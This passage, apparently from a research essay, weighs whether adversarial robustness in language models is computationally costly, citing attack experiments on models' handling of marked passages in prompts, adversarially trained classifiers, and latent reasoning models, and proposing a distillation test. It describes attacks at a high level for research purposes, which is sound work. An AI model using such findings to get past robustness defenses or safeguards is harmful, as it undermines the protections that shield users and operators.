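The arithmetic tasks favour the second reading. A program of a few lines could defeat every attack that Zaremba and colleagues allowed, by deleting the marked passage before it reached the model. The robust rule therefore takes little computation, and the model's errors at low effort come from failing to apply an instruction in its prompt. The classifiers of Howe and colleagues also support this reading, since after adversarial training they resisted most attacks without any written reasoning.

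The long-text requests fit the hard-to-compute rule better, because a model has to combine several pieces of information to recognize that a request is harmful. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, found that models that compress their reasoning into a few hidden vectors are generally less robust than models that write it out. This is what we would expect if robust answers needed many steps, although the two kinds of model are also trained differently. But extra reasoning also helps on ordinary problems, by about ten points on the unaltered pictures above. Robustness would be computationally special only if it needed much more computing than ordinary accuracy does, and none of these experiments measures that difference.

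One test would be to train a model to give the same robust answers as a model that reasons at length, but with little or no reasoning. If it resisted new attacks as well as the slower model did, the robust rule would take little compute to run. If every such attempt failed while longer reasoning kept working, that would support the hardness explanation in a way that the experiments on image classifiers have not.
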